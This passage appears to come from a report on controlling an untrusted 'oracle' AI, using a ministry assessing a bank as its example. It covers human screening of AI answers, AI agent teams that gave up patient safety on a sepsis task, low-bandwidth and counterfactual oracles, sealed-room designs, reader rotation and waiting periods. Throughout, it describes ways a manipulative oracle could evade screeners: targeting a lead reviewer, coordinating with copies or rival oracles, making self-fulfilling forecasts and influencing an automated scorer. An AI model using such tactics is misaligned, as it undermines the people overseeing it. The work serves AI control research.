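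For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which the researchers described as usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for what to look into when checking that particular answer.

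Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done about as well as the people who spent 20 minutes on each.

The research made participants more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in right answers more. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Many participants searched for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took that as support. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

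Asking a ministry's analyst to write down a view of the bank before opening the oracle's page may not protect the ministry. These participants did something close to that for every question, and it didn't protect them. It might help more to change the grounds for approval, so that an analyst who has found nothing either way reports that and does not approve the page. Analysts following this rule would reject more honest answers, and nobody tested it in this experiment.

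The suggestions failed partly because they were poor. Specialists judged that, on average, only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. An oracle that was manipulating its reader would have a reason to hide its mistakes, which GPT-4 did not, so the ministry should not let an oracle advise whoever screens its answers.

In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions with the older model GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Participants who also read one argument for each option, a very short form of debate, were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

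These results seem to conflict with an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had taken fewer turns in the conversation (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). This suggests that many answered what they already knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. That strategy raises the score as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it gives no protection on the questions for which the ministry needs an oracle.

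All of this evidence concerns unintentional mistakes on difficult questions, judged by people outside their own field. An experienced bank examiner would probably do better than a freelancer with 20 minutes and a search engine. But GPT-4 did not choose its mistakes to get past the screener, as a manipulative oracle might.

### Judgment calls

Experts also have difficulty judging answers when a question has no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and models judge AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. As with advice about a bank, nobody can look up which proposal is better. Four experienced researchers separately scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

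Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After it, agreement rose to 68% for preferences a researcher held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. Part of the rise comes from leaving out the less confident judgments, so it doesn't measure the effect of discussion alone. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of the opposite pair, so one partner persuading the other can't alone explain the rise.

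The ministry could copy that arrangement by having two pairs of screeners discuss an answer separately, then comparing the pairs' verdicts. Discussion can correct a misreading, and keeping the pairs apart preserves some independence. Kota's models gained nothing from discussion, but they were answering factual questions from the same articles, which left less to misread.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the preference was clear, and estimated that another researcher would agree with 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Almost all the other models, including some of the strongest at general tasks, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

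Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 comparisons between proposals written for different research questions. That implies that it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention in such comparisons to how directly a proposal answers the question. Eighteen cases are too few to be conclusive, but an AI screener choosing between two oracles' advice on the same bank would also be comparing two answers to the same question.

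With only 92 comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking among models means little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers. Their results still give the ministry no reason to let a model decide alone whether advice is wise, though a model may be much better at checking whether the advice states the bank's capital correctly.

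Agreement with researchers is an imperfect standard because the researchers may be wrong. The proposals were also sincere, and a screener who cannot tell which of two sincere proposals is better will probably struggle even more with one written to mislead.

### When each screener leaves the checking to another

In the example, the three screeners were as careful on a committee as they would have been alone. Psychologists have doubted this about groups of people since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané studied why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. People tend to feel less responsible when others share the responsibility, an effect called diffusion of responsibility, and teams of AI agents show something similar.

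In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and assigned each to a different coder.

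The teams sacrificed much more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one to five points for the two weakest models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies, some of which closely resemble a screening committee. No coder could finish a part until a reviewer had approved it. The reviewers were either separate agents, the other coders or the manager, and in one version they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

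To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Each coder had kept to its own part, which is usually what a developer wants, but none had taken charge of the result.

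Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it, helped most. This worked well for three of the five models, and more reliably when the manager also wrote a document at the start stating the safety requirements. The combination again did best on a second job, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, although one model's team still fell short by eight points. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

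The experiments used only Claude models, which were building software, with no oracle trying to get past them. Still, a ministry could easily make the same mistake if it asked one screener to check the figures, another the law and a third the economic reasoning. Each could properly approve their part of the page about the bank without anyone considering what the whole page would lead a deputy minister to do.

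Carelessness of this kind can cancel the benefit of a committee. If each of the three screeners relied on the others and caught only 33% of manipulations, the committee would let through about as many manipulations as a single gatekeeper who caught 70%. It would also reject 27% of honest answers, compared with 10% for the single gatekeeper.

Naming a lead is risky when the material may be manipulative, because the oracle can then target the person whose opinion counts most. The ministry can limit this risk by letting the lead stop an answer but not approve one alone, so that an answer that persuades the lead must still persuade everyone else. The lead should also judge the page before hearing the others' votes, or the last check may become a count of approvals.

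### A two-person rule in European law

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organization that uses AI for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database, may not act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check that unlocks a phone.

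This amounts to unanimity with two screeners, and checking separately matters as much as the number of people. The Act's preamble sets a fairly loose standard for separate checks. The two people may work for the same organization, one of them may operate the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. A log showing that two people pressed a button doesn't prove that the second looked at the photographs before agreeing with the first.

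Two officers who each catch 70% of false matches would together miss 9% of them if their misses were unrelated. If a fifth of false matches involve people so alike that any officer would confirm them, and each officer still catches 70% overall, the two would together miss about 21%. The officers can compare photographs, but an analyst judging a forecast about a bank has nothing so direct to check.

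The Act also exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so the exemption could cover many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it, along with other duties for high-risk systems of this type, to December 2, 2027.

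## Limiting and rotating the people who read the answers

A screening committee has to read whatever the oracle writes. The ministry can also reduce people's exposure to the oracle by limiting what it may say, who reads it and for how long. These restrictions range from banning conversation to hiding some answers from everyone, and the stricter ones usually make the oracle less useful.

### No conversation, and questions fixed in advance

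In a conversation, an oracle can see how the deputy minister responds to each argument and drop the ones that fail. If it may send only one reply, it has to write the whole reply before it sees any reaction. But then neither side can ask the other to clarify anything. If the ministry uses "run" to mean that depositors withdraw 30% of their money, and the oracle takes it to mean 10%, the ministry may never discover the misunderstanding.

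Babcock and colleagues would ban conversation with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. Above a higher level, they would have people handle even log files and performance figures with great care. A log file is a program's record of its own operation, and the engineers who inspect it are readers too, even if they never ask the oracle anything. Nobody knows where either level lies, and finding out is risky because, as Babcock and colleagues say of testing in general, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

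A stricter rule fixes the questions in advance. Suppose the ministry writes 20 questions about ten banks and reads nothing until it has all 20 answers. An alarming answer about one bank then can't lead the ministry to ask five more questions about that bank, so the oracle can't influence what the ministry investigates in that batch. But if an answer reveals something unexpected, the ministry has to wait for the next batch to follow it up. It could write some follow-up questions beforehand, for use only if an answer falls below a stated figure. The oracle would then have a little influence, but only over which of these prepared questions the ministry asks.

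### Short answers and the low-bandwidth oracle

An oracle that can only answer yes or no cannot choose its wording or the order of its points, so it could not leave the bank's ample capital to the last line. Engineers measure this kind of limit in bits. A choice between two answers carries one bit, and a choice among 32 carries five, because 2⁵ is 32. A 400-word page can carry about 4,000 bits even if the oracle uses only a thousand different words.

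Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle restricted in this way a low-bandwidth oracle. The owner estimates the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and draws up a list of permitted answers, all shorter than that. The oracle picks one. People read the answer and act on it, and the oracle receives a reward that depends on the observed result. The episode then ends, and the oracle's objective must not depend on anything that happens afterward.

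For a list of *n* companies and the question of which one's shares will do best next week, they suggest the reward

R = (n − r) / (n − 1),

where *r* is the rank that the chosen company actually achieves. With 32 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the ninth earns 0.74 and naming the worst earns nothing.

People read this oracle's answer before the result is known, so the answer can help cause that result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against questions where naming an unlikely possibility would make it likely. "Which bank will fail first?" is one of the worst questions the ministry could ask, because naming a bank could make it fail. The safest questions are those whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle gives one.

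Some useful questions have no measurable answer until someone arranges a comparison. In his 2019 post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to safe oracles, Armstrong considered how to choose among a million research projects. The funder pays for the team the oracle names and another picked at random, then rewards the oracle if its team has done better after a year. Naming one project in a million takes only 20 bits, so a short answer can still be valuable.

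The ministry loses the oracle's explanation. Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to release it, but say the limit would severely reduce its usefulness. A short answer can also do great harm if people simply obey it. If the ministry guarantees deposits whenever the oracle says yes, the bank's survival depends on a one-bit answer.

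Twenty yes/no answers can form more than a million different sequences, and a series of short answers might do harm that no single answer could. This is one reason the oracle's reward must not extend across several questions.

Using several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the owner believes that any five-bit message is safe but needs ten bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. The owner asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the owner can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. But if only the complete answer can be checked, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message, even though each half is on the permitted list.

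### Resetting the oracle after each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested returning the oracle to the same starting state after every answer. An oracle that remembers the deputy minister's past decisions can learn which arguments work on that person and spread a campaign over several months. After a reset, it has no record of what worked or of any campaign it had begun. The ministry has to supply the background again with every question, and the oracle can't build on its own earlier work. Including the oracle's old answers in that background can undo the reset.

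Even after a reset removes its memories, an oracle may be able to work out what it said before, because the same system in the same state would probably say it again. Similarly, copies of one model often matched each other in Ballestero and colleagues' games. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes warn that an oracle that reasons this way about its copies might cooperate with its past and future selves, which would make it better at slow, subtle manipulation. They hope that ordinary training produces oracles that ignore these links, but note that both kinds of oracle would behave identically during training.

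### A small group of readers

Showing the answers to fewer people limits how many the oracle can influence directly. This takes little effort, and ministries already restrict access to secrets in the same way. However, it does not protect the remaining readers, and an oracle can predict three familiar officials more easily than a changing group.

Exclusive access also gives those officials power over everyone else. If only three people know which of 32 banks the oracle ranks weakest, they can move their own money, rescue the bank whose directors they like, or tell the minister only the part that suits them, and nobody else can check their account against the answer. The ministry would have given the oracle fewer opportunities to manipulate people, but its own officials more. As a check on them, it could deposit a sealed copy of each answer with an outside auditor, who would open a random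 sample after a year. The auditor would be an additional reader, but would see the answers too late to affect the decisions.

### Rotating the readers

The ministry can weaken that power by replacing the readers often, but rotation also exposes more people. Suppose 2% of people would do what a manipulative answer was designed to make them do, and the ministry will receive 100 such answers.

If susceptibility is a fixed trait and one person reads every answer, the risk is 2% however many answers arrive, because a reader who can resist the first can resist the others. If 100 people read one answer each, the chance that the oracle wins over at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The ministry could reduce the risk with a single reader by testing candidates with planted answers before appointing one.

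Both arrangements have the same expected number of bad decisions. The fixed reader has a 2% chance of making all 100 decisions under the oracle's influence, for an average of two. Under rotation, an average of two readers will be susceptible, and each makes one decision. Rotation therefore replaces a small chance that the oracle influences all 100 decisions with a large chance that it influences one or two. This is better if the decisions concern 100 small banks, but much worse if a single reader could give the oracle access to the internet.

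Susceptibility may not be a fixed trait, though. If it depends on whether someone slept badly or is in a hurry, each reading might carry a separate 2% risk. One person who reads all 100 answers would then also have an 87% chance of giving in at some point, so rotating readers would not change the overall risk.

If influence instead builds up through repeated contact, rotation is safer. Suppose no one comes to trust the oracle too much after a single answer, but half of all people would do so between their 20th answer and their 100th. One person who reads all 100 answers then has a 50% chance of trusting it too much, while 100 people who read one answer each face no such risk.

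Both effects probably occur together. Suppose 2% of people give in to a single answer and half of the rest give in somewhere between the 20th and the 100th. If one person reads all 100 answers, the risk that they give in is 51%. If 100 people read one answer each, the risk that at least one gives in is 87%. With six readers who each see 16 or 17 answers, that risk is only 11%, because only six people are exposed and none of them reaches a 20th answer. The ministry should therefore replace its readers shortly before familiarity becomes dangerous, though nobody knows how many answers that takes.

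The comparison changes if several readers must agree before the ministry acts. The table shows the chance that at least one of 100 manipulative answers leads to action, if the 2% figure describes a fixed trait and the readers' weaknesses are unrelated.

| | One reader decides | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same readers throughout | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| New readers for each answer | 87% | 3.9% | 0.08% |

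A fixed group is still safer by this measure, but when three readers must agree, even full rotation carries very little risk. If influence also builds up as in the mixed example, three fixed readers would all give in about 13% of the time, and rotation is much better.

These low figures depend on the readers having different weaknesses. If one answer in a thousand would persuade anybody who read it, there is a 9.5% chance that such an answer appears among the 100, and adding readers would not stop it. The table also covers only official action. With 300 readers, the oracle would almost certainly persuade at least one, who might then act without waiting for the others.

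Rotation also makes it harder to notice changes in the oracle's answers. Someone reading their first answer can't tell that the oracle's answers about a bank have recently become more pessimistic. An experienced predecessor could brief them, but if the oracle has already influenced the predecessor, the briefing passes that influence on and partly defeats the purpose of rotating.

### A reader in a sealed room

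*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes locking the reader in with the AI. Its design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of zero. Each episode also has a time limit.

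The AI chooses its words only to maximize reward in the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward. Causing a bank run would therefore not increase its reward. For the same reason, the operator can hold a full conversation with the AI, which the milder restrictions forbid.

That reasoning requires the AI to understand its own situation correctly. It might instead believe that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that an operator could change that number after leaving. Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such beliefs by making the AI favor models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the AI will probably lose interest in the outside world eventually. The proof assumes that any accurate model which tracks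 outside events during an episode needs more memory than one that doesn't. They tested this assumption on ten simulated control tasks and found that successful programs generally used larger networks in larger environments, but they call this evidence preliminary. The algorithm would need far too much computation to run.

Even if all this works, the operator still leaves having read the answer. The AI's reward depends on the operator's rating, whatever happens to the bank. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, this rewards a convincing answer, and a correct one only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The operator can't telephone a bank examiner or wait until April to see whether a forecast comes true before rating it. A deputy minister who hopes that the bank is sound might give a high rating to an answer that says so, then leave the room and do nothing.

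Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of deception as something people can fix by trial and error. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the team understands the problem better and asks for the best argument against the next proposal. That approach suits mistakes that people discover and survive, but not a one-time decision about whether to let a bank fail.

The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), considers a more serious worry, that the AI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it receives a high reward. The paper replies that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. But the paper also says that the operator might serve the AI unknowingly, and an operator who doesn't know this can't decide to stop. A deputy minister responsible for the bank may also not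 be free to do nothing.

The journal version adds two variants meant to reward correct answers. In the first, two AIs debate in the room, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the second, the operator reads the AI's text and then estimates the chance of some event, and the AI chooses text that it expects to make such estimates more accurate.

### Answers that sometimes nobody reads

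Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle limits readers the most, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody ever sees. Suppose the ministry wants to know how much money depositors will withdraw from the bank in April.

1. The oracle writes down its forecast, and nobody looks at it yet.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability such as 1%, whether to erase the forecast.
3. If the draw doesn't erase it, the owner shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.
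4. If the draw does erase it, people never see it. An automated system keeps a private copy, waits until the end of April, compares the copy with the actual withdrawals and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where *F* is the amount that depositors actually withdraw, *o* is the forecast, and I_E is 1 if the forecast is erased and 0 if it is not. *S* is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the withdrawals it expects if nobody reads the forecast. In that case the forecast can't affect depositors, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing one for its effect on them.

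In the newspaper example, suppose the bank has a 12% chance of a run if no forecast appears. An oracle scored on published forecasts would predict that a run is certain, which would make one very likely. A counterfactual oracle would predict 12%, and publishing that forecast would lower the actual chance to 10.9%.

The reported figure is therefore a little wrong once people have read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies and learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those forecasts fell to zero, but profits came out 30% higher than predicted whenever investors saw the forecast. Heitzig objects more generally that anyone reading the answer already knows that its premise, that nobody will read it, is false. He would have the oracle report a set of values instead. Under mild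 assumptions, this set is a range from the figure for a world without an answer to the self-fulfilling figure that repeated questioning would reach. For the bank, that's 10% to 12%. If the chance without a forecast had been 65%, the range would run from 65% to 90% and be much less informative for the ministry.

Heitzig's objection matters least when the ministry wants a warning, because it then needs to know what will happen if nobody warns it, and it hopes its response will prove the forecast wrong.

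The practical drawbacks are larger. If the ministry asks ten questions a week and the draw erases 1% of the answers, the oracle learns from about five answers a year. A higher rate would train it faster but leave the ministry without answers more often. The ministry must also be able to measure the result after an erasure, so it can ask whether a deposit guarantee would save the bank only if it is prepared to issue the guarantee without seeing the answer. The automated scorer also has to be secure, or the oracle could try to influence the scorer instead of people.

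According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for using this design had the oracle predict what people would have produced if they had done the work themselves. The ministry could ask for the report that its own examiners would write after two months at the bank. The one time in 100 that the answer was erased, the examiners would spend two months producing that report, and a program would compare the two texts. The rest of the time, the ministry would have a report at once. The oracle would aim to imitate an honest examiner, so it would have no reason to write more persuasively than one.

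*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking the system to suppose that its output will be deleted and have no effect, so that no answers actually have to be erased. However, if this supposition contradicts the system's training data, almost any probability might count as a correct answer. As a precaution, a second copy of the system would judge whether showing people the answer could do harm.

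### Several oracles, each scored on unread answers

After an erasure, the ministry will be tempted to ask about the bank again. Armstrong and O'Rourke say it must not put the same question to a second oracle. If it always did, people would read the second oracle's answer in 99% of the cases where they had not read the first one's, so the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read a forecast. Rubi and Johannes expect users to break this rule by rephrasing the question.

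A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that this would tie every answer to a very improbable world, where frustrated people ask repeatedly and hear nothing. With a 1% erasure rate, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. He preferred to limit repeat questions.

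Two owners can cause the same problem without breaking any rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. The same would happen in the newspaper example if two papers had separate oracles. Each oracle would do best by reporting the chance of a run among depositors who have read the rival paper. Both can be right only if they both report 10%, 60% or 90%, the forecasts that come true because people read them. If each keeps adjusting to the other, a first forecast of 12% leads them to 10%, but a first forecast of 65% leads them to 90% and probably to a failed bank.

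Neither oracle intended to cause a run, and neither sent the other a message. Erasing one forecast makes no difference when readers still have another just like it. A single random draw that erased both forecasts would fix this, but rival owners would have to agree to share the draw. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a reliable solution needs oracles that predict a world where no oracle can exist, and nobody knows how to train such an oracle.

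In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong conceded that deliberate cooperation between oracles could defeat both of his designs. Oracles that expected each other to reason alike might do each other favors without communicating, as Yudkowsky had argued. Two counterfactual oracles could each include something in an answer that would later earn the other a high reward, and several low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute part of a longer message. Armstrong added that such cooperation isn't automatic, because it depends on how the oracles make decisions, what they gain and what precautions their owners take.

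Forecasts that overlap in time raise a related concern. A commenter on *Contest* pointed out that an oracle predicting next month's documents might reproduce something harmful that another AI would have written by then, and that a chain of such oracles could pass back harmful text from much further in the future. To prevent such chains, the commenter later proposed that after any erasure, people should stop using oracles until the period covered by the erased forecast has passed. If the ministry asked ten questions a week, with a 1% erasure rate and 30-day forecasts, it would have no oracle about 30% of the time.

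### Goals that extend beyond one question

The low-bandwidth oracle, the counterfactual oracle and the sealed room all rely on the AI pursuing reward only in the current episode. Another critic of *Oracle paper* described an oracle that gives the same harmful answer to every question until someone reads it. Armstrong answered that the oracle would get no reward for this, because the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. When a commenter objected that this just assumes good behavior, Armstrong replied that the builders choose the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time.

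Rubi and Johannes doubt that choosing the reward settles what the oracle learns to pursue. An oracle that tries to answer each question accurately and one that tries to maximize its total accuracy over its lifetime behave the same in training if no training answer affects a later question. Once deployed, the second might give a misleading answer so that people ask it many easy questions later. A counterfactual oracle could also do this by distorting its description of the world where no one reads its answer, in order to influence people in the real world. Rubi and Johannes think it's plausible that training normally produces the first goal, but say that current methods can neither guarantee nor test this.

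Choosing among oracles by their past accuracy can also favor those that make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues ban training on events after deployment, and their ban also covers choosing between saved versions of a model by how accurate their predictions turned out to be. A ministry could easily break that rule while believing it was being careful. If it compared five oracles' published forecasts with what happened to the banks and kept the most accurate oracle, it might select the one whose forecasts had contributed most to the outcomes they predicted.

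## Waiting before acting on an answer

The ministry could adopt a rule that no decision based on an oracle's answer takes effect for two weeks, no matter who reads the answer. The delay might help because the impression that the page about the bank made on the deputy minister might fade, and officials would have time to check what the oracle wrote. Some of the oracle's forecasts would come due, so the ministry could compare them with events. People who never saw the page could also object to the decision.

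If the ministry leaves the page in a drawer for two weeks, the only benefit is that the answer's influence on its readers fades. The delay also gives staff time to check the answer and raise objections, but they have to do that work. Testing forecasts against events takes time that extra staff can't shorten, and it is possible only if someone asked for forecasts that come due within the two weeks.

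### How quickly persuasion fades

Several research groups have used an AI to persuade people and then questioned them again later. In an early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. The resulting drop in belief had not faded significantly after ten days or two months.

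The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper because participants had been screened inconsistently and the public data contained stray rows. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. The summary accompanying the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, still describes an effect that remained after two months.

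In larger experiments on political opinions, the persuasive effect faded considerably. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment on support for American presidential candidates in which about a third of the effect remained after a month.

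*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, of 2,782 people questioned again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but people had already made the first donation by then.

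The follow-ups that found fading came at least a month after the conversation, so they don't directly measure how much of the effect is left after two weeks. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion each day and 39% is left after thirty days, 64% is left after two weeks and 91% after three days. Some of the effect was still there after ten months, so fading probably slows over time, and the first two weeks may remove a little more than this estimate.

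Waiting periods may also do nothing to reduce an answer's influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that shifts in moral judgment had not faded after two weeks, although only 47 people returned for the follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, likewise found no decline after 14 days in participants' willingness to accept that they might be wrong.

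All these people had talked with a chatbot and then gone back to their lives. A deputy minister would probably reread the page before deciding, which would renew the impression, so the ministry should take the page away during the wait if it wants the impression to fade. A two-week wait that weakens the influence of a false alarm would also weaken the influence of a true warning.

Correcting a false belief works better than waiting for it to fade, but someone has to know that the belief is false first. In the 2026 experiments in which models argued for conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the belief the AI had induced.

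### Whether people use the time

Consumer law has relied on waiting periods for decades. American statutes and regulations give buyers three days to cancel certain contracts, such as some sales made at the buyer's home. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses that had to offer this right, and they reported that few customers used it. Sovern said in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that the right might do no good, or that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can cancel.

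An experiment at Deakin University in Australia suggests why so few people cancel. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. In the version on the website of Consumer Action, an Australian advocacy group, Harrison also recalls earlier research in which people who had signed a large contract for poor educational software during a home visit were very unlikely to cancel in the ten days they had to do so.

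In these cases the purchase stood unless the buyer cancelled it. Similarly, if the deputy minister approves a merger on the first day and has two weeks to withdraw the approval, the merger will probably go ahead. The ministry should treat no approval as valid until the two weeks are over, then ask the deputy minister for a decision and fresh reasons. Officials deciding about a bank may behave differently from people buying software, but requiring a decision at the end takes no longer than allowing two weeks for withdrawal.

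In its review *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, the government agency Consumer Affairs Victoria expects cooling-off periods to help when people decide under pressure or in a passing emotional state, and when new information is likely to emerge before the period ends. It expects few benefits if problems appear only long after the purchase. Both conditions for helping also apply to the ministry, and the likelihood of new information emerging in time can be quantified.

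### What two weeks of checking can find

Suppose the page about the bank contains a flaw, and officials who work on it uncover such flaws at a rate *r* of 0.1 a day, so that finding one takes ten days on average. The probability that they find it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−rt).

For two weeks the probability is 1 − e^(−1.4), or 75%. It is 26% for three days, 50% for one week and 95% for thirty days. Only the product of rate and time matters, so a team that works twice as fast finds as much in one week as the first team does in two. If nobody is checking, the rate and the probability are both zero, however long the ministry waits.

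The rate could be close to zero even when people are trying. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who searched the web to check GPT-4's answers became more confident even in the wrong ones. But officials with two weeks can do much more than search the web, such as telephoning the bank's auditor, rebuilding the loss estimate from the loan files and asking why some filings were late.

If a flaw appears only after the ministry acts, its discovery rate during the wait is zero, whatever the officials do. For example, the page may be right about the bank's accounts but wrong about how depositors at other banks will react to a forced merger. Suppose that 60 of 100 flawed answers have flaws that checking could uncover, and the other 40 have flaws that appear only after action. Two weeks of checking exposes about 45 of the 60. This leaves about 55 flawed answers, nearly three quarters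 of which no amount of checking would have exposed. Another two weeks would expose about 11 more, but the total could never exceed 60.

### Events and outside objections

Events during the wait can expose an error that nobody found in the files, but the ministry has to ask for the right forecasts. Suppose the oracle puts the chance of a run over the next twelve weeks at 60%, the honest figure is 12%, and the risk is spread evenly over the period. The chance of two weeks without a run is then about 86% under the oracle's figure and 98% under the honest one. Two quiet weeks are therefore very weak evidence about which figure is correct.

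The ministry would learn more if it also asked the oracle, at the same time, how much depositors will withdraw on each of the next ten working days. If the oracle forecasts 30 million a day and depositors take out 5 million, the ministry has reason to doubt the page within a week. The test works only if depositors don't hear about the forecast. Even if the small forecasts are accurate, the large one could still be wrong, since it may rest on different reasoning.

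People who haven't read the oracle's page can help with a problem that fact-checking misses, which is the influence of the order in which the facts appear. The oracle's alarming page mentioned the bank's ample capital last. An examiner given only the proposed decision and the bank's accounts would choose where to start, and would probably look at the capital early. If the examiner sees no reason for a forced merger, the deputy minister has to explain what the accounts leave out.

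The proposal sent to these objectors should not repeat the oracle's reasoning, because that would make them indirect readers of the oracle. The objectors must also be few and able to keep a secret, since news that the ministry is considering a forced merger could start a bank run. For a less sensitive decision, such as a new rule on bank reporting, the ministry could publish the proposal and let anyone object.

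### Deadlines and the cost of waiting

Suppose the page ends with a warning that the bank will fail on Friday unless the ministry guarantees its deposits by Thursday. If the ministry waives its delay whenever an answer calls for haste, the oracle controls when the delay applies. It can then get the ministry to act on a page that would not survive two weeks of checking by persuading the deputy minister that there is no time to check.

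The deadline may still be real, because bank runs can be fast, and a ministry that ignored every urgent warning would eventually let a bank fail. A reasonable compromise is to waive the delay only on evidence that doesn't come from the oracle, such as the central bank's own record of money leaving the bank. The ministry can also prepare emergency measures before it consults the oracle. A short loan against good collateral might keep the bank open over the weekend, and officials could use those days to check the case for a full guarantee.

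How long to wait depends on what each day of delay costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the page contains a flaw the officials could find by checking, and that acting on the flawed page would cost $1 billion. At a detection rate of 0.1 a day, the first day of checking has about a 1% chance of preventing that loss, so it is worth roughly $10 million. The value of a further day halves each week, because the officials are increasingly likely to have already found any flaw they could find.

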